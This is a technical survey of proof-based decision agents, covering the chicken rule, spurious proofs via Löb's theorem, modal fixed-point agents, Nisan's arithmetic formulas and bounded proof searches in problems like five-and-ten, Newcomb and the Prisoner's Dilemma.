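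Every agent fails in some world, because for any agent, someone can write a world program that punishes whoever takes the same action as that agent. Fallenstein didn't think this excused the failure in the example, where the agent intuitively would have fared better by choosing differently. In the punishing world, a different choice wouldn't have helped, because the agent always takes the same action as itself.

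A stronger formal system handles any particular example of this kind. If U() depends on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent and the agent reasons in set theory, the agent can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and take the right action. But someone can then write a corresponding world in which U() depends on whether set theory is consistent.

Fallenstein was most concerned that nothing alerts the agent to the mistake. An agent that gives up has discovered that S is too weak for its problem. Here S proves exactly one utility for each action, as in the five-and-ten problem, and action 2 is optimal relative to S by Slepnev's definition. The definition is coherent, but which action it counts as optimal depends on what S implies about worlds in which S is unsound.

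### The objection of March 2013

In March 2013, a LessWrong user had already argued against the rule based on the order of its tests. The example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between the two agents described at the end of the previous section, which differ only in that order. A() first tests whether S refutes defecting, and A′() first tests whether S refutes cooperating. Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but A() gives up when they play each other.

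The proof starts from a model in which Peano arithmetic, the agents' system, is inconsistent. In that model, A() defects and A′() cooperates, so A() gets 5, the highest payoff, and A′() gets 0, the lowest. Theorems must also be true in this model, so S can't prove any utility except 5 for A() defecting, or any except 0 for A′() cooperating. A′() won't cooperate, since 0 is the lowest payoff. If A() found theorems giving a utility for each of its actions, it would defect because of the 5, but it wouldn't get 5 because A′() doesn't cooperate. A sound S can't prove something false about the action A() takes, so A() must fail to find such a theorem for at least one action.

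The poster concluded that, in general, S can prove at most one utility for the action that the rule tests first, namely the one that U() returns in a model where S is inconsistent. This also explains the zeros in the table above.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed the result only for identical agents. He asked whether you should cooperate with an innocent-looking modification of yourself if you can't prove that it won't exploit you. He thought updateless decision theory was essentially a theory for a single player that looks for exact logical copies of itself, and that games between different agents probably needed a big new insight.

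Another reader suggested dropping the rule. The agent would look through all theorems of the form "A() = a implies U() ≥ u" and return the action with the highest u, or an error if there is no highest. This needs a stronger oracle, which can report the final output of a machine allowed to keep revising its answer. The poster showed that such an agent always returns an error. If S proves that the agent returns an error, then S also proves of each action that the agent doesn't take it. S therefore proves arbitrarily high bounds for every action, so there is no highest bound and the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, S does prove that the agent returns an error, so it does return one.

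The reader conceded this and tried a different form of the rule, in which the agent goes through a single list of S's theorems and takes the first action it finds refuted. The poster answered that two agents with different lists might still cooperate if S could prove that their first refutations would concern the same action. Without such a proof the problem returns, because S always has a model in which everything is provable, and the agent's theorems always depend on what it does in that model.

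### Proofs about something that accompanies the choice

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, that the agent can fall for a spurious proof about something other than its action. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem pictures a number only when it is about to pick that number, and brain scans show that it will picture 5. If it picked 10, it would picture 10 instead, which contradicts the scans, so any utility follows from its picking 10. The post argues that the rule doesn't prevent this, because the proof concerns the picture and never states which number the agent picks. A second example replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. The scans and the predictor's design are enough to prove that the prediction is 5, so picking 10 again leads to a contradiction.

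A reader of the post didn't see why the agent should picture both numbers. The reader would have imagined two worlds, one where the agent pictures and picks 5 and another where it pictures and picks 10. The poster replied that the agent in the example does take 5, and that the question is what follows from supposing it takes 10. The reader still thought the picturing was a mental quirk rather than anything fundamental.

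Neither example works against the oracle agent. If S proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that picking 10 would mean picturing 10, then S also proves that the agent does not pick 10. Under the rule, the agent picks 10 if S has any proof of this, however indirect. A sound S therefore can't prove that the agent will picture 5, or that a perfect predictor will predict 5. Someone outside may know these things from a brain scan, but adding them to the agent's axioms would make the agent pick 10, which would make the axioms false.

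The objection has more force against an agent with a proof limit, which may check for refutations less thoroughly than it searches for utilities.

The post's broader criticism is that the rule is a "hack" that rules out one contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual, the situation in which the agent acts differently. Fallenstein's example supports this criticism better than the brain scans do, because in that example the rule works as designed and the agent still misjudges the action.

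### The same mistake without the rule

Removing the chicken rule does not remove the mistake, because the proof search itself can have the same effect as the rule does in the oracle agent. The agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has no such rule, but in a model where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it finds the proof it is looking for, that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 1 and gets 0.

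According to the post, the fault is that the derivation runs backwards from effect to cause. The first inference is from the agent's action to the claim that the proof search, which causes the action, must have succeeded. The second is from that claim to what Peano arithmetic proves. In a causal graph, cutting the arrows into the decision node would block the first inference, but the post concludes that logic has no good equivalent yet.

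The example first appeared in a comment by its author, where the agent does follow the chicken rule and tests the safe action, which always pays 5, before the risky one. The example fails with that order. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, the agent would take the safe action, so Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes the risky action, then Peano arithmetic is consistent and the action pays 10. The agent therefore takes the risky action and gets 10. Testing the risky action first restores the intended result.

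Someone replying to the comment suggested a charitable reading, that the agent may be reasoning that freely taking the risky action would cause Peano arithmetic to be inconsistent. The person who suggested this mostly didn't believe it, and it is hard to believe, because whether Peano arithmetic is consistent doesn't depend on what one program returns.

*Troll Bridge* presents the same reasoning as a story. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay behind for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway. Its code allows this only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Crossing therefore yields −10 if this is provable,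 and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent stays behind, although Peano arithmetic is consistent and the bridge was safe.

One reader thought these theorems were right for an onlooker but wrong for the agent. On this view, an onlooker who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent, while still deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. The post's author was more inclined to say that the problem demands too much of any theory of counterfactuals than to defend the agent's conclusion.

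Another proposal was to distrust every proof that uses the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic as a key step. The reply was that this would require a very unusual logic that still supported ordinary reasoning, and that nobody had said how to build one.

### Proposed replacements

As the result of Benson-Tilsen suggests, the rule is hard to replace. Other proposals therefore change what the agent supposes, or how it searches.

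When people consider a supposition such as "If Gore had won in 2000", they keep most of what they know and drop whatever conflicts with it. One commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that the agent could do the same by listing its knowledge in a fixed order. To evaluate action a, it would start with "A() = a", then add the axioms of S, then the code of U() apart from A(), and finally the code of A(), skipping any item that contradicts the ones already accepted.

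The idea was new to Slepnev, who thought the difficulty lay in "U() apart from A()", because the world may contain disguised copies of the agent. The commenter thought the agent might manage with many separate facts about the world and discard the ones that conflict, but admitted that how to order those facts was still a really difficult question.

In the example with the consistency of S, the agent's conclusion would depend on the order. If "S is consistent" comes before the code of A(), the supposition that A() returns 1 conflicts with the code, so the agent drops the code and correctly concludes that action 1 yields 10. If the code comes first, the agent instead drops the consistency of S and concludes that action 1 yields 0.

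*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* has the agent reason about modified copies of itself. The world program takes the agent as an input, and an operator called CounterfactuallyDoing builds a copy that returns a given choice in a given situation and otherwise behaves like the original. The original then looks for theorems about what the world returns when given the copy that picks 5 and when given the copy that picks 10. These theorems don't mention the original agent's decision, so a proof of that decision can't make them vacuously true, and the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

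In the world that depends on the consistency of S, this agent would prove no exact utility for either action, because it can't rule out that S is inconsistent. The oracle agent's failure is more misleading, because that agent proves that action 1 yields 0.

The drawback is that the agent no longer recognizes what else depends on its decision. A commenter observed that the operator is essentially the same as setting a node and cutting the arrows into it in causal decision theory. The commenter doubted that it would handle the problems for which people had developed proof-based agents, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which the driver can't tell one motorway exit from the next. The poster replied that the aim was only to make very simple decisions possible, and that the same notation might express other decision theories.

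The post acknowledges a failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. Each modified copy has its move built in, so the opponent defects against both copies. The agent finds that the opponent defects either way, so it defects too. In Nesov's world2(), the operator would replace A() but leave agent2() unchanged, which removes the dependence that ambient control was meant to find.

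*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* turns to a logic that tracks how often a proof uses each premise. One commenter saw no urgent need for a new formalism and traced the trouble to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. The commenter was impressed by how far this substitution had worked and unsurprised that it had limits. The commenter added that because the fault is so specific, it isn't particularly hard to invent formalisms that avoid it in the five-and-ten problem.

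A 2023 LessWrong post kept the material "if" but changed the search to one that needs no oracle. For each action in turn, the agent goes through the proofs of Peano arithmetic in order of length until it finds a utility for that action. If it finds a proof that it does not take the action, it takes the action immediately. The post assumes that every action has a provable utility, so the search always ends.

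If the shortest proof of a utility for some action has length n, Peano arithmetic has no refutation of length n or less for that action. Otherwise, the agent would find the refutation and take the action, and Peano arithmetic could trace the finished run and prove that the agent took it, contradicting the refutation. This argument therefore requires only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, whereas the argument for the oracle agent requires soundness. The post suggests searching a little further for refutations, for instance to n + 100, to further protect against utilities derived from a refuted action.

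The chicken rule protects only against spurious proofs that refute the action. The theorem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, that action 1 yields 0, can be proved without refuting the action, and limiting the search of the paper's agent doesn't make the proof hard to find. The proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the limit, while any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than the limit.

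The 2023 post also jokingly advised humans to immediately do anything they conclude they definitely won't do. Nesov then pointed out that the idea was already known as the chicken rule. He added that agents written in provability logic don't need the rule as a separate step, and that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes the result work without an oracle.

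## Restating the oracle agent as a formula and as a finite search

The oracle agent uses its oracle only to check whether S proves a given statement P, and arithmetic can express "S proves P" as □P. Replacing each oracle call with □P therefore gives a definition that needs no oracle, although it no longer describes something a machine could run. In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) rewrote Slepnev's agent this way, with Peano arithmetic as S, and worked through the proofs in full.

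Nisan's agent either cooperates or defects. It is a formula with four clauses:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates, it defects.
2. Otherwise, if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent defects, it cooperates.
3. Otherwise, if there are numbers a > b such that Peano arithmetic proves that cooperating pays a and defecting pays b, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise, it defects.

The diagonal lemma allows the clauses to mention the formula they define. This standard result does for formulas what quining does for programs. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

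Clauses 1 and 2 are the chicken rule. What they do depends on how much Peano arithmetic proves about itself:

- If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it proves everything, so clause 1 applies and the agent defects.
- If it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, it also proves, by the first case, that the agent defects. Clause 2 applies and the agent cooperates.
- If it doesn't prove its own inconsistency, neither clause applies, and the agent compares payoffs.

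The third case is the one that actually holds, and Nisan needs to assume only this. The assumption is weaker than Slepnev's assumption that S is sound and slightly stronger than assuming that S is consistent. It excludes the kind of system that made the oracle agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Nisan first wrote that the function behind the definition was computable, then withdrew this in an exchange with gRR. If the agent were computable, Peano arithmetic would prove what it does by tracing the computation, and the agent would act contrary to the proof. The agent's action is a definite fact about numbers that Peano arithmetic can't prove.

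In clause 3, "there are numbers" sits outside the proof, so the agent has to find a particular payoff that provably follows from each action. One of Nisan's open questions was what happens if those words move inside the proof, so that Peano arithmetic only has to prove "there are numbers a > b such that cooperating implies payoff a and defecting implies payoff b". The agent then cooperates in every world, because Peano arithmetic can prove this statement by cases, using no facts about the payoffs. If the agent cooperates and receives u, the numbers u and u − 1 fit, because the implication about defecting has a false premise. If it defects and receives u, the numbers u + 1 and u fit, because the implication about cooperating has a false premise.

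### Two players with one formula

In Nisan's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The players, A₀ and A₁, use the same formula with different indices, so Peano arithmetic has to prove that they act alike.

If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, clause 1 makes both players defect. If it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, clause 2 makes both cooperate. In the remaining case, suppose A₀ cooperates. By clause 3, it has proofs that cooperating yields a and defecting yields a smaller number b. Cooperating can only yield 1 or −1, and defecting 0 or 2, so a is 1 and b is 0. Any other number would refute an action. But A₀ gets 1 for cooperating only if A₁ cooperates, and 0 for defecting only if A₁ defects. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the players act alike, so A₁ has the same two payoffs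 to compare and also cooperates. The same argument works with the players swapped.

So A₀ and A₁ act alike in all three cases, and Peano arithmetic can prove this without proving which case holds. It then proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both players cooperate.

Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev doubted that the theorem was needed for a properly defined agent, and Nisan later posted a proof without it. The corresponding result for the game in which cooperating and defecting swap roles took longer to prove. Clause 3 searches only for proofs in favour of cooperating, so the result requires showing that no such proof exists, which Nisan could at first only conjecture.

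### From programs to two equations

Nisan's clause 3 ranges over infinitely many possible payoffs. With a finite list of outcomes, a much simpler logic is enough. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev represented the action and the outcome by one sentence each, neither with a free variable for an action. The outcome sentence depends on the action sentence only because the action sentence refers to the outcome sentence by its code number.

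*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to obtain such sentences from programs. Its simplest example is the following pair:

```
def U():
    if A() == a1: return 10
    else: return 5

def A():
    if S proves "A() = a1 implies U() = 10": return a1
    if S proves "A() = a2 implies U() = 10": return a2
    return a2
```

Let a be the statement "A() = a1" and u the statement "U() = 10". The world returns 10 exactly when the agent takes a1. The agent takes a1 exactly when its first test succeeds, since everything after that test returns a2. The code therefore yields two equations:

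u ↔ a
a ↔ □(a → u)

Substituting the first into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since "a → a" is a logical truth, S proves it, so □(a → a) is true, and therefore a is true. The agent takes a1 and gets 10.

In the second equation, a appears on both sides, but on the right it appears only inside a box. The fixed point theorem of provability logic guarantees that such an equation has a solution without a in it, and that all solutions are provably equivalent. One can find it by calculating truth values at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so every boxed statement is true there. Level 0 corresponds to Nisan's first case, in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and level 1 to the second. Peano arithmetic proves the solution if it is true at every level. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the solution is actually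 true if it stays true from some level on.

Now suppose a2 yields 10 instead. Then u ↔ ¬a, and the second equation becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which simplifies to a ↔ □¬a. At level 0, □¬a is true, so the agent takes a1. At every higher level, a is false, because □¬a requires ¬a at all lower levels and a is true at level 0. If both actions yield 5, u is false, so a → u again amounts to ¬a, and a has the same truth value at each level as before.

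| Level | 10 for a1 | 10 for a2 | 5 for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| 1 | a1 | a2 | a2 |
| 2 and above | a1 | a2 | a2 |

The bottom row shows the agent's action. In the middle column, the agent takes a2 because its second test succeeds. In the last column, both tests fail, so it returns its default.

Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* presents the same equations as a choice about chocolate. The agent says "yes" if it can prove that saying "yes" leads to chocolate, and otherwise says "no". If the rule is that only "no" earns chocolate, the agent says "no" and gets chocolate, provided Peano arithmetic is consistent. In this case a is equivalent to □⊥, as the middle column shows, so the agent says "no" only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that it will.

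In the first column, by contrast, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes a1, and therefore also proves, spuriously, that a2 would yield 10. This is harmless because the agent stops at a1, which does yield 10. The agent needs no separate chicken rule because it checks the best outcome first, and if Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to that outcome.

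The general version allows m actions and n outcomes. The agent collects every provable pair "action i implies outcome j" and takes the action paired with the best outcome. To turn this into a formula, one lists every set of pairs that the oracle might confirm, runs the code on each set, and records the action returned. The formula for action i then lists the sets for which the code returns i. Two actions and two outcomes give 2⁴ = 16 sets, and three actions and four outcomes give 2¹² = 4,096. The number is always finite, so an ordinary program can work out what the oracle agent does in any world that such equations describe.

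The format also allows more than one action. In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second to get home. Slepnev adds a coin toss at each intersection. One sentence determines what the driver does after heads, and another determines what he does after tails. Four outcome sentences, one for each pair of tosses, state whether he gets home. He gets home for one pair in four if he continues after one result and exits after the other, but never if he does the same after both. An agent that searches for the greatest number of true outcome sentences finds the strategy that gets him home for one pair.

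### Putting the decision into the axioms

These versions still separate the proofs from the rule that acts on them, and a searcher that accepts only one theorem can exploit the separation. Nesov's *Consequentialist formal systems* (May 2012) proposed that the formal system itself should decide. For every statement B and number v, it adds the axiom:

if □B implies U = v, and U is at most v, then B.

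The agent introduces a new symbol B and takes action 1 if it finds a proof of B and action 2 if it finds a proof of not-B. Suppose action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5, and no outcome exceeds 10. A proof of B would lead to 10, so the axiom makes B a theorem. The agent finds a proof of B and takes action 1.

The condition is now "S proves B" instead of "the agent takes action 1". A proof of the opposite decision refutes the old condition but not the new one, because to refute the new one, S would have to prove that something is unprovable.

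A reader named Stuart showed that the axioms are inconsistent. Let B be a contradiction ⊥ and v an upper bound on utility. Since ⊥ is false, the axiom's condition, "□⊥ implies U = v", must also be false. The system thus proves □⊥, and with it that every statement is provable. Each axiom then reduces to "if U = v, then B", for any v and any B. If U has only finitely many possible values, one of these axioms applies for each B, so every B follows. Nesov accepted the objection. Stuart suggested replacing the "if" with a rule of inference, so that nobody could apply it backwards, but Nesov preferred to keep standard rules and the proposal remained unfinished.

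### Contradicting predictions up to a bound

The other way to do without an oracle is to keep the agent as an ordinary program that halts. Such a program can't prevent S from eventually proving its action, but it only has to delay that proof until it has decided. In his March 2012 post on the diagonal method, Nesov showed how long the delay has to be.

In Newcomb's problem, the natural proofs don't depend on how the agent works, so a programmer can write them out and measure them. Let L be the length of the longer one. An agent that lists proofs by length has a theorem for each action by the time it has gone through all proofs of length L. Only theorems with proofs of at most L symbols can influence it. Nesov therefore puts a finite diagonal step in front:

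```
def A():
    for each proof in S of at most M symbols:
        if it proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:
            return a
    for each proof in S, shortest first:
        if it proves "A() = a implies U() = u":
            if a has no value yet: value[a] = u
        if every action has a value:
            return the action with the greatest value
```

The bound M has to exceed L because the first loop must also find refutations that combine two short proofs. Suppose one proof of at most L symbols assigned 0 to action 1.

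1. The natural proof, also of at most L symbols, assigns 1,000,000 to action 1.
2. U() has only one output, so the two proofs together refute "A() = 1". Joining them takes c more symbols, for a total of at most 2L + c.
3. If M is at least 2L + c, the first loop finds this refutation, or an earlier one, and returns the refuted action.
4. S has then proved something false about A(), which a sound S can't do.

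If S is sound, the second loop reaches no proof of a conflicting theorem before it stops. The agent finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and takes one box. As in the search from 2023, S would only need to be consistent, because it can trace the run of the first loop.

According to Nesov, this gives the same guarantee as the oracle but requires knowing L. A reader called endoself objected that L may depend on the bound, because the bound is part of the agent's code and changing the code can change the length of proofs about the agent. Raising M to cover 2L might raise L, and there may be agents for which no M is high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. He said that L doesn't depend on the bound in his example, but that in general one needs an L that remains an upper bound after one has set M.

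Whether such an L exists depends on how fast L grows with M. Suppose the natural proofs take 1,000 symbols plus 20 for every digit of M, and joining two proofs takes 100. With M = 2,400, L is 1,080 and 2L + 100 is 2,260, which is within the bound. Proofs that only quote the agent's text grow about this slowly. But suppose the world contains a predictor like the earlier one, which copies the agent only after checking S for proofs of a contradiction up to M symbols long. The obvious proof that the two agree then grows far faster than M, so raising M doesn't bring that proof within the bound.

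### A search that finds its own bound

The oracle had come in partly to get rid of an arbitrary limit, as a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* recalls, and M is such a limit again. Eleven days after Nesov's post, Slepnev published *A model of UDT without proof limits*, in which the agent measures L instead of receiving it:

1. Search for proofs of "A() = a implies U() = u" until there is at least one for every action a.
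2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for one of "A() ≠ a". If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the greatest utility from step 1.

Nesov's agent checks for refutations first, but this one must first find some theorems whose lengths it can measure. Those theorems may be spurious. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the search first finds a proof that action 2 yields 0. The proof has to include its conclusion, so Slepnev expects it to be longer than the source code of U(). For a world this simple, 10ᴸ symbols are then far more than enough for the natural proof that action 2 yields 10. The two proofs together refute action 2, so step 2 finds the refutation and the agent takes action 2. But a sound S can't refute an action that the agent takes, so the search never found the spurious proof.

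A reader asked why step 2 couldn't use L + 1 instead of 10ᴸ. If a spurious proof starts by refuting the action, the refutation is shorter than the whole proof, so step 2 would find it even with the lower bound. One reply agreed that L + 1 should work in practice and called the faster growth "psychological reassurance" that also makes the agent easier to reason about. Another pointed out that with L + 1, proofs of length L and L + 10 could give an action different utilities, and nothing would make the slightly shorter proof more natural. With 10ᴸ, step 2 ensures that any rival proof is enormously longer. In Nesov's words, the agent takes the first argument it finds and will "actively defend it against any close competition".

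The faster growth is necessary if a spurious proof doesn't go through a refutation. If the natural proof has length m, step 2 can expose the conflict only when L + m + c is below 10ᴸ. Slepnev concedes that the agent will fail where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. He thought someone could probably construct such a world, but he had not found one. Gaps of this size do occur for the limited-search agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which is built differently. A function that grows faster than 10ᴸ would cover larger gaps, but no choice of function covers every world.

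The search is also far longer than Nesov's. If L is 100, his bound is a little over 200 symbols and Slepnev's is 10¹⁰⁰. Step 1 may also never end. If U() runs forever after one of the actions, a sound S has no theorem that gives this action a utility, so the agent keeps searching even if the other action would yield a utility of 10. The oracle agent would learn that no such theorem exists and give up.

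A commenter pointed to a result that, for each n, set theory can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, using a proof whose length is only polynomial in n. S may therefore be able to predict the agent with a proof much shorter than a trace of the agent's run. As with the 2010 agent, though, that proof can't be short enough for the agent to find.

The correctness argument depends on how the programmer wrote U(), and may fail for a logically equivalent program. Slepnev didn't mind this, since he agreed with Nesov that worlds with the same output can pose different decision problems.

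### A predictor weaker than the agent

Neither finite search solves a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor fills the second box if it can prove, with its limited computing power, that the agent takes one box. Otherwise it leaves the second box empty. The agent can prove much more, including what the predictor will do, by tracing the predictor's run. Once the agent knows what is in the second box, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, so it takes both and the predictor leaves the second box empty.

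In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a reader argued that the predictor's proof can't exist, because an agent that searches further would find it too, infer that it doesn't take both boxes, and then take both. Slepnev replied that in his formulation the predictor also has a stronger formal system, which may even include the consistency of the agent's system as an axiom, so the predictor can have short proofs that the agent lacks. He still considered it proved that his agent fails here, and wondered whether an agent that looks for theorems of another form could succeed.

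Nesov had suggested applying the diagonal step to the predictor. If the agent finds, within M steps, a proof that the predictor expects one box, it takes both. The predictor expects one box only if it has proved that the agent will take one box, so a sound system never produces such a proof within M steps. The agent might still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects one box, which is all it needs. Dai objected that tracing the predictor would still yield a proof that it expects one box. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute, and that the agent decides as soon as it has the conditional theorem, before it has traced the predictor. Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov thought it might try to make all sorts of facts unpredictable, provided they remained predictable given its own decision.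 He had no proof that the agent and the predictor would then settle on one box, and he put finding such a proof first on his list of open problems.

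## How search order and default actions decide what the agent does

The finite searches of Nesov and Slepnev differ in what they look for first, how long they keep looking, and what they do if they find nothing. These details can determine what a program does even when it has no payoffs to compare. Slepnev had posted the simplest example in 2010, under the name Cousin it, as a puzzle about what the following program returns.

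```
def main():
    if a proof of at most N symbols shows main() = 1: return 1
    if a proof of at most N symbols shows main() = 2: return 2
    if a proof of at most N symbols shows main() = 3: return 3
    return 0
```

The program returns 1. S can prove from the first line that the program returns 1 if "main() = 1" has a short enough proof, and by the length-limited version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The program returns 1 rather than 2 only because the test for 1 comes first. If we swap the first two lines, the same argument shows that the program returns 2.

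A reader asked why the argument doesn't also show that the original program returns 2. S would need a short proof that if "main() = 2" has a short proof, then the program returns 2. But the program reaches its second line only if the first search fails. If S were inconsistent, both statements might have short proofs, and the program would return 1. The proof would therefore have to rule out a short proof of "main() = 1". The obvious way is to check every string of up to N symbols, which would make the proof far longer than N.

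The program never reaches its default, 0, as long as N is large enough for the Löb proof. With a limit of ten symbols, all three searches would fail and it would return 0. Some readers expected 0 even with an enormous limit. One argued that the program must determine its own output in order to determine its own output, and so on until it hits the limit. In the discussion under his original post, Slepnev (Cousin it) replied that this regress rules out only one proof, and that the program will find another.

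He had started from a different design, which goes through all the proofs once and returns k as soon as it finds a proof that it returns k. He called this problem "way more crazy" and didn't know the answer, which he thought might depend on how the proof checker works. The program in the puzzle in effect performs the same search, but its answer is predictable because the list is sorted, with all the proofs about 1 at the front.

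### The same proof with a different action attached

Slepnev's two cooperating programs each look for a proof that their outputs match. They cooperate if they find one and defect otherwise. Suppose we exchange the two actions in both programs:

```
def A():
    if a proof within A's limit shows A() = B():
        return defect
    return cooperate
```

The argument for cooperation relied on the code only to show that the outputs match if both programs find the proof. This is still true, because both programs now defect when they find it. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on what the programs do with the proof, so both find it and defect. If both searches had failed, both programs would have cooperated.

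| Opponent | Cooperates on finding a proof | Defects on finding a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always defects | defects | defects |
| A copy of itself | cooperates | defects |

In the first two rows, the programs take the same action for opposite reasons. Against an opponent that always defects, the original program finds no proof and defects by default. For the modified program, finding a proof would make the outputs match, so by Löb's theorem it finds one and therefore defects. The action the programmer attaches to the proof changes the result only in the last row. There, the logic guarantees that the two copies act alike, and the attached action determines whether they reach the best joint outcome or a bad one.

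By contrast, changing only the default to cooperation makes the program cooperate with everybody, as Slepnev pointed out to a reader of the original post who suggested it. The reader had reasoned that if A() finds no proof and is about to defect, B() must be about to defect too, so their outputs match and both should cooperate instead. The reader replied that B() would have the same change, but Slepnev answered that a player does better by defecting against someone who cooperates regardless.

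Nesov tried to encode a player's preferences in the order of its proof search. A() would rank the four pairs of moves from best to worst for itself, look for a proof of each pair in turn, and play its move from the first pair it could prove. As an earlier section described, the second search depends on S being able to prove that the first one failed. If S can only prove this by checking every string, each limit on proof length has to be exponentially larger than the one before. With an alphabet of two symbols and a first limit of 100, the second search would have to cover proofs longer than 2¹⁰⁰ symbols.

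Another commenter suggested adding an axiom to S for the second search, stating that the first search failed, which would remove the need for longer limits. Two players with conflicting preferences would still search in different orders. A reader asked about this case and was told that the scheme doesn't solve the bargaining problem.

### Five choices in one design

A utility maximizer involves the same kinds of choices. Its designer has to fix the order of the proofs, the order of the actions, whether to stop at the first theorem, the proof limit and the default. The agents described so far combine them in different ways:

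| Agent | When it stops searching | Proof limit | If it lacks a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (2010) | after every string | N symbols | ignores the action; returns 0 if it has no theorem at all |
| First complete comparison | once each action has a theorem | none | keeps searching |
| Oracle agent (2011) | after one utility for each action | none | gives up |
| Modal agent | after every pair of action and outcome | none | ignores the pair; takes any action if no pair is provable |

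The order of the proofs only breaks ties for the exhaustive agent, but it can lead the agent that acts on its first complete comparison to choose badly. The oracle agent's choice depends instead on the order in which it tests the actions for refutations.

Programmers often choose the default action without giving a reason. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, the two-action program defaults to the last action, while the program for many actions defaults to the first. Neither choice matters in the worlds the post is about, where some action provably leads to some outcome.

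### Searching from the best utility down

If the number of possible utilities is finite, the agent can try them in descending order and act on the first success:

```
def A():
    for each possible utility u, highest first:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if S proves "A() = a implies U() = u":
                return a
    return the default action
```

Suppose that S is sound and proves the true payoff of every action. The search then succeeds by the time it reaches the best true payoff. It can't succeed earlier, at a higher utility, because the theorem it acted on would be true and the agent would get more than any action yields. The agent therefore gets the best payoff, although its code contains no chicken rule.

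Checking the highest utility first serves the same purpose as the rule. Suppose the possible utilities in the five-and-ten problem are 10, 5 and 0, and S refutes action 2. S would then also prove, spuriously or not, that action 2 yields 10. Since the agent checks 10 first, it would take action 2, unless action 1 came earlier in the search and S also proved that action 1 yields 10. If the agent takes action 2, S proved a falsehood when it refuted that action. If the agent takes action 1, S proved a falsehood about its utility, because action 1 never yields 10 in this problem. A sound S therefore doesn't refute action 2.

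Slepnev's modal version of this agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious theorems. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* originally said that the modal version makes spurious implications unprovable, but Fallenstein pointed out in a comment that harmless ones, like those in the previous section, remain provable. orthonormal concluded that one only has to eliminate the "malignant" ones. Slepnev accepted the correction and changed the post.

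Adding an unattainable utility, such as 1,000, to the top of the list would remove the harmless ones as well. S would prove that an action yields 1,000 only if it also proved that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then take it, so S would have proved a falsehood.

Under the same post, Slepnev remarked that the chicken rule had disappeared from the modal version and that he couldn't remember why anyone had needed it. Fallenstein reminded him that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility for each action, and guessed that the descending version hadn't been obvious at the time. Demski gave another reason to keep the rule. An agent that uses probabilities has to calculate the expected utility of an action given that it takes that action. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, the calculation divides by zero, and searching from the top down doesn't prevent this.

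Descending search also needs a highest utility to start from, so it can't begin if the possible utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

### When the search finds nothing

In the following world, the better action has no proof within the limit:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 5
    run a calculation of a million steps
    return 10
```

Let the limit be 10,000 symbols. The proof that action 1 yields 5 takes 2,000 symbols, and suppose that every proof of a utility for action 2 has to follow the calculation and takes more than a million. The search then finds a theorem about action 1 and nothing about action 2. What the agent does next depends on how its designer treats a missing theorem. The last column shows what would happen if the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10:

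| Treatment of the missing theorem | Action | Utility if it ends in 10 | Utility if it ends in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the action | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Assume a utility of 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Take action 1 by default | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Take action 2 by default | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Give up | none | none | none |

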